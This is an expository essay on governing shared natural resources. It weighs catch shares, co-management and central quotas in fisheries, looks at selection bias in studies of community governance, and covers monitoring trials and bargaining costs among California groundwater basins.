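A total catch limit caps what the whole fleet may take in a year. A central agency usually sets it from scientific estimates and closes the season once the fleet reaches it. Catch shares divide that limit among fishers, companies or communities. The best-known kind, the individual transferable quota, is a right to catch a fixed percentage of the limit, and its owner can sell or lease that right. Under co-management, fishers and the agency share authority over the rules, which often cover gear, seasons and who may fish.

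A total limit can protect the fish and still reward whoever catches them fastest. Suppose ten boats may take 1,000 tonnes a year between them, and fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. If a boat catches *r* tonnes a day and the whole fleet catches *R*, then

the boat's catch for the year = 1,000 × *r* / *R*.

If ten boats share a quota of 1,000 tonnes and each catches 5 tonnes a day, the season lasts 20 days and each boat lands 100 tonnes, which sells for $100,000. One owner then spends $40,000 a year on a bigger engine and catches 10 tonnes a day. That boat now lands 182 tonnes and the others 91 each, so its owner is about $42,000 a year better off. This pushes the other owners to buy bigger engines too. When nine boats have them, the tenth lands only 53 tonnes, worth $53,000. With a bigger engine it would land 100 tonnes and earn $60,000 after paying for the engine. Once all ten boats have bigger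 engines, the season lasts ten days, each boat lands the same 100 tonnes as at the start, and the fleet is $400,000 a year poorer.

Economists call this the race to fish. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe its other harms. Boats land their fish all at once, so much of the catch is frozen or canned instead of sold fresh, and crews take more risks in bad weather.

With catch shares, each owner in the example has a right to 100 tonnes, and buying a bigger engine doesn't increase that amount. An owner can therefore wait for a calm day or a better price. The share is also worth more if the stock grows, which gives its owner a reason to support a cautious limit. That reason may be weaker for a skipper who leases the share from someone ashore. Any quota can also tempt crews to throw back low-value fish to leave room for more valuable ones.

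Co-managers could instead ban the bigger engines, which would restore the 20-day season. But a rule about one kind of equipment leaves fishers free to compete by improving another kind. Lobster boats in southwest Nova Scotia must be no longer than 15.2 metres, but no rule limits their width. The inshore boats there were less than 3 metres wide in the 1970s and averaged 4.6 metres by 2012.

Many fisheries combine co-management, central quotas and catch shares. An agency can set the total catch, give part of it to a cooperative and let the members decide who fishes where. Co-management and quotas are therefore rarely separate alternatives. Catch shares don't necessarily create new centres of authority either. Their owners decide when to fish but don't make rules for anyone else, so a fishery with 500 quota owners may still have only one rule-maker.

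### Catch shares and collapse

The most influential evidence for catch shares is Costello, Gaines and Lynham's *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008). They used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted tradable quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. By 2003 about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, and the proportion was about half as high among fisheries with tradable quotas as among the others.

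The researchers matched the 121 catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries elsewhere, because governments might have given shares mainly to fisheries that were already healthy and because many of the 121 were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Each year under catch shares lowered the probability of collapse by roughly half a percentage point, about enough to cancel the worldwide upward trend in collapses.

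Catch is an imperfect guide to the number of fish. If a government cut fishing by 95 per cent to let a stock recover, the fishery would count as collapsed even as its fish began to return. Costello and colleagues accepted that their catch-based measure might exaggerate the number of collapses, but there was no worldwide database of fish stocks to use instead.

Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, raised a more serious objection, that the condition of a stock can influence the choice of rules. Fishers may agree to divide a catch more readily when there are profits to share, and a government may impose quotas in an emergency. In data on about 800 species, they found that fisheries that later adopted quotas were already following different trends from the rest.

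To get around this, they looked at whether countries used quotas for other things, such as hunting, water or pollution. A country that uses quotas elsewhere is more likely to adopt them for fish, whatever the state of its stocks. This method and a second one, which adjusted for changing conditions, indicated that quotas reduce collapse. The second gave an average reduction of 7 to 8 percentage points, though the benefit took about a decade to appear. The re-analysis weakens the original argument for cause and effect but supports its conclusion. Some doubt remains, because governments that run good pollution markets may also police their fishing fleets better.

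Studies that use direct estimates of fish stocks are less favourable. Isaksen and Richter report that Chu (2009) found stocks sometimes grew, sometimes shrank and sometimes did not change significantly after tradable quotas were introduced. Essington (2010) found no change in the average stock or catch in North America, but less variation, especially in catches and in the proportion of fish that boats removed.

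Catch shares could reduce the number of collapses without changing the average stock size. Suppose that without catch shares, nine stocks stand at 105 units and a tenth has fallen to 5, while with them, all ten stand at 95. The average is 95 in both cases, but only the first includes a collapse. Variation may matter more than the average for resilience. However, most of these studies did not follow fisheries through an identified shock, and most stocks with direct estimates are in rich countries that can afford to make them.

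The 2008 study also doesn't show that catch shares beat co-management. Its other 11,014 fisheries had regimes ranging from open access to strict central limits. It left out community fishing territories because they were too small for its catch data, and it could not separate the effect of dividing a catch limit into shares from the effect of having a limit.

The evidence on the race to fish is clearer. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with fisheries that had not, and compared how catches were spread over the year. Catch shares lengthened the season on average, but in a few cases the season became shorter, mostly for cheaper species in fisheries that catch several kinds of fish. Fishers may hurry through the cheap species to leave more time for the valuable ones. A longer season is good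 for prices and safety, but it is little evidence of whether a fishery could withstand a shock.

### What studies of co-management measured

Three large studies support co-management, each using a different method. In *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011) scored 130 co-managed fisheries from existing studies on their combined ecological, social and economic results. Strong local leadership was the best predictor of a high score. Individual or community quotas, social cohesion and protected areas also helped, which is further evidence that quotas and co-management can work together. Because every fishery in the sample was co-managed, the study can explain why some did better than others, but not whether co-management did better than other systems.

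Cinner, McClanahan and colleagues (2012), in *Comanagement of coral reef social-ecological systems*, studied 42 co-managed reef fisheries in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. They interviewed 960 fishers and other resource users, as well as local leaders, and divers counted fish. Of the users, 54 per cent thought co-management had benefited their livelihoods, and 88 per cent said that people mostly or fully obeyed the rules.

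The fish counts allow a comparison with other kinds of reef:

| Reef | Sites | Fish, kg per hectare | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local management | 26 | 177 | 116–261 |
| Co-managed | 27 | 350 | 265–450 |
| Closed to fishing | 16 | 619 | 417–818 |

Co-managed reefs had about twice as many fish by weight as reefs without local management. However, these counts come from one period, and villages may be more willing to look after a reef that still has fish. The comparison was also with open access, so it suggests that co-management is better than no management but doesn't test whether it does as well as a competent central agency.

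In the study, people reported better livelihoods and more compliance where Elinor Ostrom's design principles were in place, but the principles had little connection with the amount of fish. Access to markets and dependence on fishing mattered more. As Cinner and colleagues point out, people can organize to exploit a resource as well as to sustain it. Exclusive fishing territories, which economists often recommend, had the lowest compliance. Some villagers explained that intruders in motorboats were gone by the time they had paddled out to stop them.

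*A systematic review of co-managed small-scale fisheries* (D'Armengol, Prieto Castillo and colleagues, 2018) coded 91 cases from 67 articles. Ecological conditions improved in 29 of the 40 cases with ecological data. Adaptive capacity, the outcome closest to resilience, increased in 16 of 22 cases and fell in the other six. In one fishery, the partnership could not cope with natural swings in the fish population and ended after three years with the stock depleted.

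Only 23 of the 91 cases used control groups, and 44 relied on what users remembered or believed about earlier conditions. The review found that fisheries with flexible or experimental management gained more adaptive capacity, but this finding is partly circular because a willingness to experiment is close to what adaptive capacity means. More usefully, it found that partnerships representing diverse interests were more likely to report improvements. This fits the idea that connected groups notice more, although the sample was too small to separate diversity from other causes. In a practical guide, Smallhorn-West and colleagues (2023) warn that badly run co-management can be worse than no management. Studies of failed partnerships may also be less likely to be published.

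### Newfoundland's cod

In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast, after foreign trawlers had badly depleted the cod off Newfoundland. Federal scientists estimated the stock, and a minister in Ottawa set a total catch limit. Central control removed most of the foreign boats and should have let the cod recover.

The scientists relied partly on how much cod the offshore trawlers caught per hour. Suppose a stock shrinks from ten schools to five, but a trawler with sonar still finds one school a day. Its catch per hour stays the same although half the fish have gone. Inshore fishers set nets and traps in fixed places near the coast, so their catches fell. Barnett and Anderies, drawing on a 1994 study by Finlayson, report that these fishers worried in the late 1980s that the stock couldn't sustain so much fishing, and that the federal fisheries department did not respond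 until it was too late.

In 1989 federal scientists concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had thought and that a cautious catch would be about 125,000 tonnes, but the government, worried about jobs, allowed 235,000. It closed the fishery in July 1992, which put some 30,000 people out of work. The moratorium did not formally end until 2024, when the government set a limit of 18,000 tonnes, compared with a catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968.

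Companies with offshore trawlers had held their own allocations of the catch since the early 1980s. Dividing a limit can slow the race to catch fish, but it can't save a stock if the limit is far too high. One estimate and one minister determined how much everybody could catch, so the mistake was the kind that supporters of polycentric governance fear. A second body with its own data and some power over the limit might have forced an earlier cut. It might also have pressed for more fishing, as coastal towns with fish plants to keep open often did. No group of inshore villages could have protected cod that migrated offshore, some of them beyond Canada's 200-mile zone.

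### Two lobster fisheries

Barnett and Anderies provide a closer comparison, between the lobster fisheries of Maine and southwest Nova Scotia. They returned to Port Lameron, the pseudonym of a group of villages in southwest Nova Scotia that Ostrom had discussed in 1990. In both places, fishers had once defended informal territories by shunning intruders or damaging their traps, but the two governments treated these customs very differently.

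| | Maine | Southwest Nova Scotia |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the trap limits | Licence holders, by a vote in each zone | The federal fisheries department |
| Traps allowed | 600 to 800 | 250 to 375 |
| Season | All year | November to May |
| How newcomers get a licence | From a waiting list | From an existing holder, in one district for over C$500,000 |
| Landings since 1975 | Up 4.8-fold (all US) | Up 3.6-fold (all Canada) |

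Maine fishers and state officials lobbied for more control, and a 1995 state law set up zones with elected councils. In Nova Scotia, the federal government set trap limits in 1968 and began to enforce them seriously in the 1980s. In 1983 about a hundred fishers burned and sank two of its patrol boats. The government then created committees where fishers could give advice, but the minister still made the final decisions. In a 2012 survey of 113 fishers, 61 per cent said they seldom or never went to their associations' meetings, and many of them thought they had no influence.

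Barnett and Anderies concluded that the Nova Scotia fishery was more vulnerable than Maine's because its users had less power to change the rules. This is plausible, but it was largely a prediction, since lobster had flourished on both sides of the border. One likely reason is that the overfishing that ruined the cod fishery also removed a major predator of lobster. Rising landings are therefore weak evidence that either Maine's or Canada's rules worked.

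Success also made both places less diversified. Around Port Lameron, lobster supplied 40 per cent of fishing income in the 1970s and 82 per cent in 2012. When prices fell, some fishers tried to catch more, which pushed prices down further. In autumn 2012, 61 per cent of licence holders voting in one Nova Scotia district rejected a temporary cut in the trap limit from 375 to 300 that could have eased the glut. The result shows that a vote alone doesn't make people willing to adapt. Barnett and Anderies blame this kind of refusal on years of distrust.

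Wiber (2017) suggests that coordination in Canada's Maritime lobster fishery may be difficult because the people involved hold conflicting values. If so, more meetings between the decision-making centres would help only a little. Maine's arrangement has a different weakness, which is that licensed captains vote but their crews do not.

### Maine's lobsters in warmer water

The Gulf of Maine warmed rapidly after the early 2000s. During a marine heatwave in 2012, Maine's lobsters shed their shells weeks early, the catch reached the market before processors were ready for it, and prices collapsed. The state responded the next year by creating a marketing body that the industry pays for through its licences, but it left the fishing rules unchanged. *Understanding social resilience in the Maine lobster industry* uses interviews and oral histories to examine whether the industry can still handle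 threats as well as it once did.

The fishery faced a harder test when surveys found fewer young lobsters. In 2023 the interstate commission that oversees the fishery agreed to raise the minimum legal size if the number of young lobsters fell by 35 per cent. New data soon showed a fall of 39 per cent. Many lobstermen opposed the increase. They argued that the surveys missed young lobsters they were seeing elsewhere and that Canadian competitors would gain. Maine withdrew its rule raising the minimum size in early 2025, and the commission repealed the increase.

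Officials in Newfoundland acted too late after fishers raised the alarm, whereas in Maine scientists raised the alarm and fishers used their influence to stop the response. The Maine fishers may have been right about the surveys, but people with the power to change rules can also use it to keep existing rules in place. An inventory of adaptive capacity would list that power as a strength in either case.

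By 2026 the warnings had become stronger. Leonard (2026), in *Decline in baby Maine lobsters is warning to the fishery, study finds*, reports University of Maine research that found an 80 per cent drop in baby lobsters along the state's middle coast. Part of the cause may be a loss of food, which zone councils cannot reverse. WGAN's *Researchers link species of plankton to survival of Maine lobsters* (2026) describes a plankton species that lobster larvae depend on and that researchers warn is moving north.

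The lobster industry is still doing fairly well. Landings fell from over 130 million pounds in 2016 to about 86 million in 2024, but prices have been high. Erdenesanaa (2026), in *NOAA report finds Gulf of Maine warming slowed for now*, reports that ports such as Stonington and Friendship are busier than they were about twenty years ago. The water was slightly cooler in 2024 and 2025, though federal scientists expect the warming to resume. A lobster takes about seven years to reach legal size, so we can learn little from today's catch about how the fishery will cope with the shortage of young lobsters.

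### Which fish, which state and which shock

These studies disagree largely because they cover different fish and different governments. Adult lobsters stay local enough for a zone's rules to make a difference there, though their larvae drift with the currents. Cod roam much further. If a village leaves 100 fish in the water and 90 swim away to be caught by others, the village gets only a tenth of the benefit of its restraint. A mobile stock therefore needs a limit that covers its whole range.

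A central catch limit also requires a state that can count fish and inspect landings. This is difficult where thousands of small boats land dozens of species on scattered beaches, and co-management may be the only practical choice in such places. Isaksen and Richter found that quotas worked better where governments protected ownership well and where the species grew fast and sold for a high price. Many fisheries had either the right institutions or the right biology, but few had both. Results from Iceland may therefore not apply to West Africa, nor those from a Kenyan reef to offshore cod.

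Researchers could learn more from comparing how Maine's zones and Nova Scotia's districts come through the next marine heatwave in the Gulf of Maine than from another count of successful fisheries. They would have to pair places that started at similar temperatures, because warming that harms lobsters in water near their upper temperature limit can help them in colder water. If Maine's fishers changed their rules sooner and lost less of their stock and income, the case for giving users the power to change rules would be much stronger. If the stock fell just as far despite the earlier changes, speed would have mattered less than Barnett and Anderies expect.

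That comparison would not test catch shares, since neither inshore lobster fishery divides a total catch limit among its boats. To test them, researchers would need to compare neighbouring stocks of the same species under equally cautious limits, some with shares and some without. Fishers with shares might accept a lower limit after a heatwave because they expected a share of the catch once the stock recovered. But they might resist it if they had borrowed heavily to buy their quota and had payments due that year.

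## How the choice of cases biases the record

The fisheries, forests and canals in these studies are not a random sample. Researchers study places they can reach, aid agencies start projects where they expect them to work, and regimes that collapsed long ago have left little to study. If successes are more likely than failures to enter the record, local governance will look better than it is. This bias could also distort the comparison between polycentric and centralized governance, but only if the two kinds of regime enter the record in different ways.

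### How a regime comes to be studied

Elinor Ostrom looked for features shared by long-lived institutions, a group that excludes those that failed early. Drawing conclusions from survivors alone can lead to survivor bias. Suppose 1,000 villages make rules for their pastures in the same year, and each regime has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, whatever its rules. After 200 years, about 134 regimes would remain (1,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰). If 80 per cent of the original villages had rising fines for repeat offenders, about 80 per cent of the survivors would too. A researcher who visited only the survivors might credit the fines, although the regimes had survived by luck. The researcher would need to compare them with the other 866 villages to see the mistake.

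Selection bias is harder to notice because success usually means that an institution lasted. Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, takes sustainability to mean mainly that an institution lasts, because few studies measure results rigorously enough for a stricter definition. If researchers choose a regime because it lasted and then judge it by whether it lasted, they will almost always count it as a success.

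Journals and researchers also have reasons to prefer successes. When most scholars expected users to ruin a shared pasture, a village that had looked after one for centuries was a more surprising finding than another ruined pasture. Agrawal notes a tendency to pick successes for single case studies. The appeal of self-government may add to this tendency, since Baldwin and colleagues found that some case studies of polycentric governance assume good results instead of testing for them.

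The choice of where to do research, or where to place projects and guards, can make governance look better or worse than it is. Villages near a road are easy to visit, but they are also near markets, and Cox and colleagues cite research linking markets to weaker cooperation among irrigators and to overfishing on reefs. A researcher who stays near the road may therefore see communities that cooperate less than most. Aid projects often favour promising places. Staff on the project in Nepal's Indrawati valley, for example, looked for reliable water and willing users. But a study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was in trouble.

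### The arithmetic of missing failures

Suppose 40 of 100 polycentric regimes succeed, and researchers write up half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. The published record would then contain 20 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 77 per cent, almost twice the true rate of 40 per cent.

More generally, if a share *p* of regimes succeed, and researchers write up a success with probability *s* and a failure with probability *f*, then

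published success rate = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters, so collecting more cases in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. If researchers wrote up every success and a fifth of the failures, there would be twice as many cases, but the figure would still be 77 per cent.

Now add 100 centralized regimes, of which 40 also succeed. The result depends on how they enter the record:

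| Regime | True success rate | Chance of a write-up if it succeeds | Chance of a write-up if it fails | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric | 40% | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| Centralized, with the same filter | 40% | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| Centralized, with more visible failures | 40% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

With the same filter, both kinds of regime correctly appear equally successful. If 60 per cent of the centralized regimes had succeeded, their published success rate would be 88 per cent. They would still rank above the polycentric regimes, but the gap would shrink from 20 points to 11. A shared filter inflates both success rates without changing their order. Different filters can make two equally successful kinds of regime appear 52 points apart.

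The filters that determine which cases get recorded probably differ between polycentric and centralized systems. A village whose rules collapse may leave no written trace, while a ministry that fails leaves budgets and audits and angers voters. The Murray–Darling's troubles led to a Royal Commission, which a quarrel between two irrigation groups would not. Scholars of self-government also have little reason to write about a centralized agency that works well. Labels add to the difference, because researchers may reclassify a failed polycentric system as "fragmented" but would still call a failed ministry centralized.

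The bias could also favour central authority. Governments publish reports on their own achievements and can keep critics away from their files, while few villages can do either. These opposing pressures are unlikely to cancel out.

The formula can also correct a published rate for an assumed filter. In the Nepal sample, water reached the tail in 53 per cent of farmer-run systems. If the filter in the first row of the table applied only to the farmer-run systems, their true rate would be about 18 per cent. Their lead over the 11 per cent for government-run systems would then shrink from 42 percentage points to about 7.

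### Too many conditions for too few cases

Even an unbiased sample may be too small to show which conditions matter. Agrawal (2001), in *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources*, compared three major attempts, including Ostrom's, to explain why some groups manage shared resources well. Another of the three, by Robert Wade, identified 14 conditions from 31 irrigation villages in one district of South India, or about two villages per condition. Other research expanded the list of conditions to perhaps 35. Agrawal called making such lists a "flawed and impossibly costly research task".

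If none of the 35 conditions has any effect, a researcher who runs a separate, independent test of each at the usual 5 per cent level still has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks significant (1 − 0.95³⁵). The conditions may also work only in combination, and 35 conditions make 595 pairs. A factor that nobody recorded, such as an unusually steady river, could also explain the results. For these reasons, Agrawal thinks many findings hold mainly for the places studied.

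Agrawal would rather researchers connect the conditions into chains of cause and effect. For example, members of a small group can see one another pumping and catch those who cheat, which gives the rest less reason to cheat. Small size and easy monitoring are then two steps in one process, and a study could check each step instead of counting them as separate causes.

Ostrom herself addressed these problems in *Working Together* (Poteete, Janssen and Ostrom 2010), which weighs the strengths and weaknesses of case studies, pooled analyses of existing cases, large field comparisons, experiments and computer models. A large field comparison can apply the same questions everywhere, but it is expensive. Pooling old case studies is cheaper, but somebody has to code each written account as a row of yes-or-no answers, and the accounts often omit information.

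Gaps in case studies can create a false correlation. Suppose half of all regimes use fines, and fines have no effect on whether a regime succeeds. Writers mention the fines in 80 per cent of the successes that have them but in only 40 per cent of the failures that do. A coder who treats unmentioned fines as absent will record fines in 40 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, so fines will seem to help regimes succeed.

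Using several methods helps because they have different weaknesses. According to ASU News' *Book encourages research collaboration across specialties*, Janssen complains that many researchers ask only questions they are trained to answer, and wants them to choose the question first. Janssen and Anderies (2013), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Study Robustness of Social-Ecological Systems*, apply this advice to small irrigation systems. They concede that the early case studies were of limited use for questions about robustness. A case study can describe only droughts that happened while someone was keeping records.

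The Pumpa canal in Nepal serves 140 households on 70 hectares. Cifdaloz and colleagues (2010) used fieldwork there to build a mathematical model of the water, the rice and the farmers' rules for sharing in different conditions. They could then vary the river's flow and see how each set of rules changed the size of the harvest and how evenly it was spread. Janssen and Anderies describe laboratory and village experiments on how people at the head and tail of a canal behave, which help test such models' assumptions about farmers. But a model includes only the shocks and responses that its builders thought of.

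### What 91 studies can and cannot show

The test of Ostrom's design principles by Cox and colleagues is the best-known attempt to learn from cases that other people wrote up. Their sample included many failures. For the eighth principle, nested layers of governance, 51 cases had enough information:

| Nested layers | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 27 | 13 | 68% |
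| Absent | 4 | 7 | 36% |

Among cases with nested layers, 27 succeeded and 13 failed, compared with 4 and 7 among those without. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) are therefore about 3.6 times as high with nested layers. If failures were only a fifth as likely as successes to enter the record, multiplying both numbers of failures by five would correct for this. The success rates would fall to 29 per cent with nested layers and 10 per cent without, but the odds would still be about 3.6 times as high with them. Such a bias therefore makes the success rates unreliable but does not create the link between nesting and success.

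Selection bias could explain the link between nested layers and success if failures with nested layers were about a quarter as likely to enter the record as failures without them. That could happen if researchers who believed in the principles overlooked failures that didn't fit. There is some evidence against this, because the 31 of the 91 studies that never mentioned the principles were at least as favourable to them as the 60 that assessed them explicitly.

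Cox and colleagues had only 22 to 63 usable cases for each principle. They had two people score how strongly each study supported the principles, but not the important details of every case. If one of the four successes coded as lacking nested layers had been coded as having them, the p-value (the chance of a link at least this strong if nesting made no difference) would have fallen from 0.065 to about 0.03, below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

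Because many cases lacked information on some of the principles, Cox and colleagues tested each one separately. If communities with nested layers also tend to have good monitors, success that is due to the monitors may be attributed to nesting. The tests also cannot show whether the institutions came before the good results, since villagers may find it easier to set up a system of fines or a council when their forest is already doing well. Cox and colleagues had no centrally governed cases for comparison, and they say they have no empirical answer to whether the principles apply to much larger systems.

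Later tests have given mixed support. On the reefs that Cinner and colleagues studied, the principles were a better guide to compliance than to the amount of fish. *Learning from regulatory failure* reports a laboratory experiment in which university students gathered a simulated scarce resource. Some groups received guidance based on Ostrom's principles for restorative justice, which helped them devise better ways to enforce their rules. The experimenters decided which groups got the guidance, so earlier success could not explain why some groups had it. But the result may not hold in communities where people have to live with their neighbours for decades.

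### What case studies are good for

Defenders of the case-study tradition point out that Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* includes a chapter on failed and fragile regimes, among them fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka and the Mojave groundwater users who could not settle their rights. According to Janssen and Anderies, the wider literature that scholars began to gather in the 1980s also contained successes and failures, and Ostrom's group coded about 100 fisheries and irrigation systems in detail.

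Ostrom also studied institutions that failed, so she could check whether they lacked the features of the long-lived ones. This is a good answer to the charge that she looked only at survivors. But the failures weren't a random sample either, since somebody had to find each one interesting enough to describe. The proportion of successes among her cases therefore doesn't show how often self-government works.

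Case studies can also show how a result came about. Cox and colleagues, drawing on work by Gautam and Shivakoti, describe two forests in Nepal that both had hired guards. Households in Jylachitti paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were taking too much from the forest by the end of the study. The two forests would have looked the same in a survey that recorded only whether a forest had guards. In the 77 cases, too, success was more closely linked with whether monitors answered to the users than with any other feature.

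A detailed history can establish the order of events, which a table of correlations can't. The West Basin records show that pumpers agreed to cut back only if enough others signed, so the agreement came before the cutbacks. This is strong evidence about how one settlement worked, but it can't show whether the same condition would have worked in other basins.

### Randomly assigning community monitoring

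Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by choosing at random which communities get an institution. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues did this in six countries at once for *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021). They compared 400 communities where they introduced community monitoring with 347 where they did not. In community monitoring, local people regularly record the state of a resource and report it to their neighbours.

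| Country | Resource | With monitoring | Without | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 | Pollution |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

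*Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit's brief on the randomized trials, explains that earlier studies covered communities that had chosen to monitor. Such communities might have looked after their forests anyway. The trials assigned monitoring by lottery, so energetic villages should be about equally common in both groups. The researchers also measured all the communities, including those where monitoring never took hold, so failures could not drop out of the results.

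Monitoring reduced resource use and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, by amounts that Slough and colleagues call modest. Effects of that size are easy to miss in a study of one country. Without adjusting for earlier conditions, a simple comparison of 39 communities with 37, as in Peru, would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if the groups differed by at least about 0.45 standard deviations. With 400 and 347 communities, a difference of about 0.14 would be enough.

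The effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru. In five countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out every quarter. Brazil was the exception, and *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links the low uptake there partly to the difficulty of coordinating leaders and residents.

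The trials don't remove every source of bias. Monitors received payment and training, and the programmes lasted only 12 to 15 months, so the results can't show whether people would keep monitoring without pay or through a bad drought. Monitoring can also move the damage elsewhere. In Uganda, forest loss rose in unmonitored areas, probably in part because villagers who feared punishment cut trees there instead.

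Most of the trials tested one feature of community management rather than polycentric governance. The Chinese trial comes closer to testing polycentric governance because it varied who received the information. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021) found in *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action* that pollution fell when volunteers' measurements went to local and provincial authorities. Posters that gave the public the same kind of information had no detectable effect. This is some of the best evidence that links between local people and higher authorities matter, although urban waterways in China differ greatly from a self-governed pasture.

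A longer trial in Namibia shows why researchers should measure the resource as well as the institution. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) evaluated a four-year programme that helped randomly chosen communities manage their rangeland and cattle together. Eight of thirteen measures of social and behavioural change showed large, lasting improvements. But the programme had no effect or a negative effect on the rangeland, cattle and household finances, possibly because the communities couldn't control grazing. A researcher who studied only how the communities cooperated might have reported a success.

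Experiments also leave gaps in the evidence. In a review of land management programmes, 3ie (2025), an organization that assesses development projects, found that studies concentrated on short-term results and paid less attention to longer-term ones that support adaptation, such as food security and health. Nor can researchers randomly assign a country one water authority or twenty. For questions of that size, the best substitute is to list every regime before the results are known and then follow them all. California's ranking of its 515 groundwater basins provides such a list, and a basin will stay on it even if its agencies collapse.

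## What coordination among many water authorities costs

A full list of California's groundwater basins also lets researchers study those where users never reached an agreement. In some of them, the transaction costs of bargaining may have been too high. These costs are the time, money and effort people spend gathering information and negotiating, monitoring and enforcing agreements. Critics of polycentric governance expect high transaction costs wherever many bodies have to act together.

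### Five kinds of cost

According to SESMAD's *Transaction costs and collective action*, an entry in a database on environmental governance, high transaction costs can undermine a policy's results as well as its efficiency. For water, it helps to separate these costs into five kinds because different people bear them.

| Cost | What it involves | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Measuring flows and finding out who takes how much | Taxpayers if a public agency does it, otherwise each body separately |
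| Bargaining | Attending meetings and hiring lawyers and engineers | Each participant, including volunteers who give up their own time |
| Monitoring | Reading meters and inspecting wells | Users, through fees |
| Enforcement | Taking holdouts to court and collecting fines | Both sides in the lawsuit, and the taxpayers who fund the courts |
| Delay | Living with the old rules until new ones take effect | Everyone who relies on the water, including people who have no seat at the table |

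The cost of delay is easy to overlook because no one is billed for it. Suppose a limit on pumping would save a basin's users $2 million a year, and they spend ten years and $5 million in legal fees agreeing on it. The delay costs them $20 million, four times the legal fees. If a drought tripled the yearly loss to $6 million, each further year of talks would cost more than all the legal fees. Bodies that agree in advance how to share a shortage, as the two areas in the Long Beach Judgment did, can bargain before the shortage makes delay more expensive.

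### Pairs and hubs

If every body has to deal directly with every other, the number of pairs among *n* bodies is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Five water authorities form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, so with four times as many authorities there are 19 times as many relationships to maintain. If each pair holds one day-long meeting a year, with one person from each side, five authorities spend a total of 20 working days a year on meetings and twenty spend 380.

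A coordinating hub needs only one link per body. Twenty bodies that each meet the hub once a year use 40 working days, counting the hub's staff. But if the hub loses its budget, all twenty lose contact at once. A second hub would guard against this, as long as the same problem could not disable both. It would raise the number of links from 20 to 40, far fewer than the 190 needed to link every pair of bodies directly.

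The number of pairs is an upper limit on the number of links. Twenty districts along a river might each deal only with their immediate neighbours, which takes 19 links, though one uncooperative district in the middle could then cut off the districts upstream from those downstream. In real systems, hubs often form without anyone planning them. The Los Angeles water associations shared an executive secretary. In Switzerland, the Federal Office for the Environment attends 17 water forums, which are regular meetings where public bodies, companies and interest groups work out decisions. Eawag, a Swiss water research institute, found that most private organizations attend only a few.

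### Bargaining in 445 groundwater basins

*How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action* (Ayres, Edwards and Libecap, 2018) provides the best statistical evidence on how bargaining costs prevent agreement. It covers 445 groundwater basins in California. In 309 of them, landowners could pump more or less as they liked. Another 105 had management plans, which might include rules for monitoring or spacing wells but generally did not limit pumping. Users in only 31 basins had obtained a court settlement that capped total pumping and divided it among them.

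In their model, users adopt limits when the total gain is at least as large as the cost of agreeing, and that cost rises with the spread of individual gains. Suppose limits would bring four pumpers $100,000 between them. If each gains $25,000, they have little to argue about. If they gain $70,000, $60,000, $10,000 and minus $40,000, the total is the same, but the last pumper will fight the limits unless the others offer compensation. One measure of the spread is

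Σ(gain − average gain)²,

which is 0 in the first case and 7,700 in the second, with gains in thousands of dollars. Each extra user whose gain differs from the average adds to the sum, so the model also predicts that agreement is harder in larger groups.

Nobody records bargaining costs basin by basin, so Ayres and colleagues used four proxies: a basin's area, its number of wells, how much rainfall varies across it, and its mix of users. They measured the mix by multiplying the share of farm wells by the share of other wells. The product is highest, at 0.25, when the shares are equal. Farmers and city utilities often have different interests. A utility plans decades ahead and gains from a high water table, while a farmer may prefer to keep pumping freely and usually holds the stronger legal right.

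Large basins with many wells also tend to gain more from limits, so comparing all 445 basins would have mixed up the effects of costs and benefits. The researchers instead compared the 31 basins that had settlements with 17 that had none but that the state considered critically overdrafted. They used well yields, rainfall, urban growth and similar data to estimate how much each basin would benefit from limits. In the 39 basins with enough data, the expected benefits did not differ significantly between the two groups.

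| Average | Court settlement (31 basins) | Critically overdrafted, no settlement (17 basins) |
|---|---|---|
| Area, acres | 182,000 | 493,000 |
| Number of wells | 604 | 2,113 |
| Mix of farm and other wells | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Connected to the state's aqueduct system | 77% | 35% |

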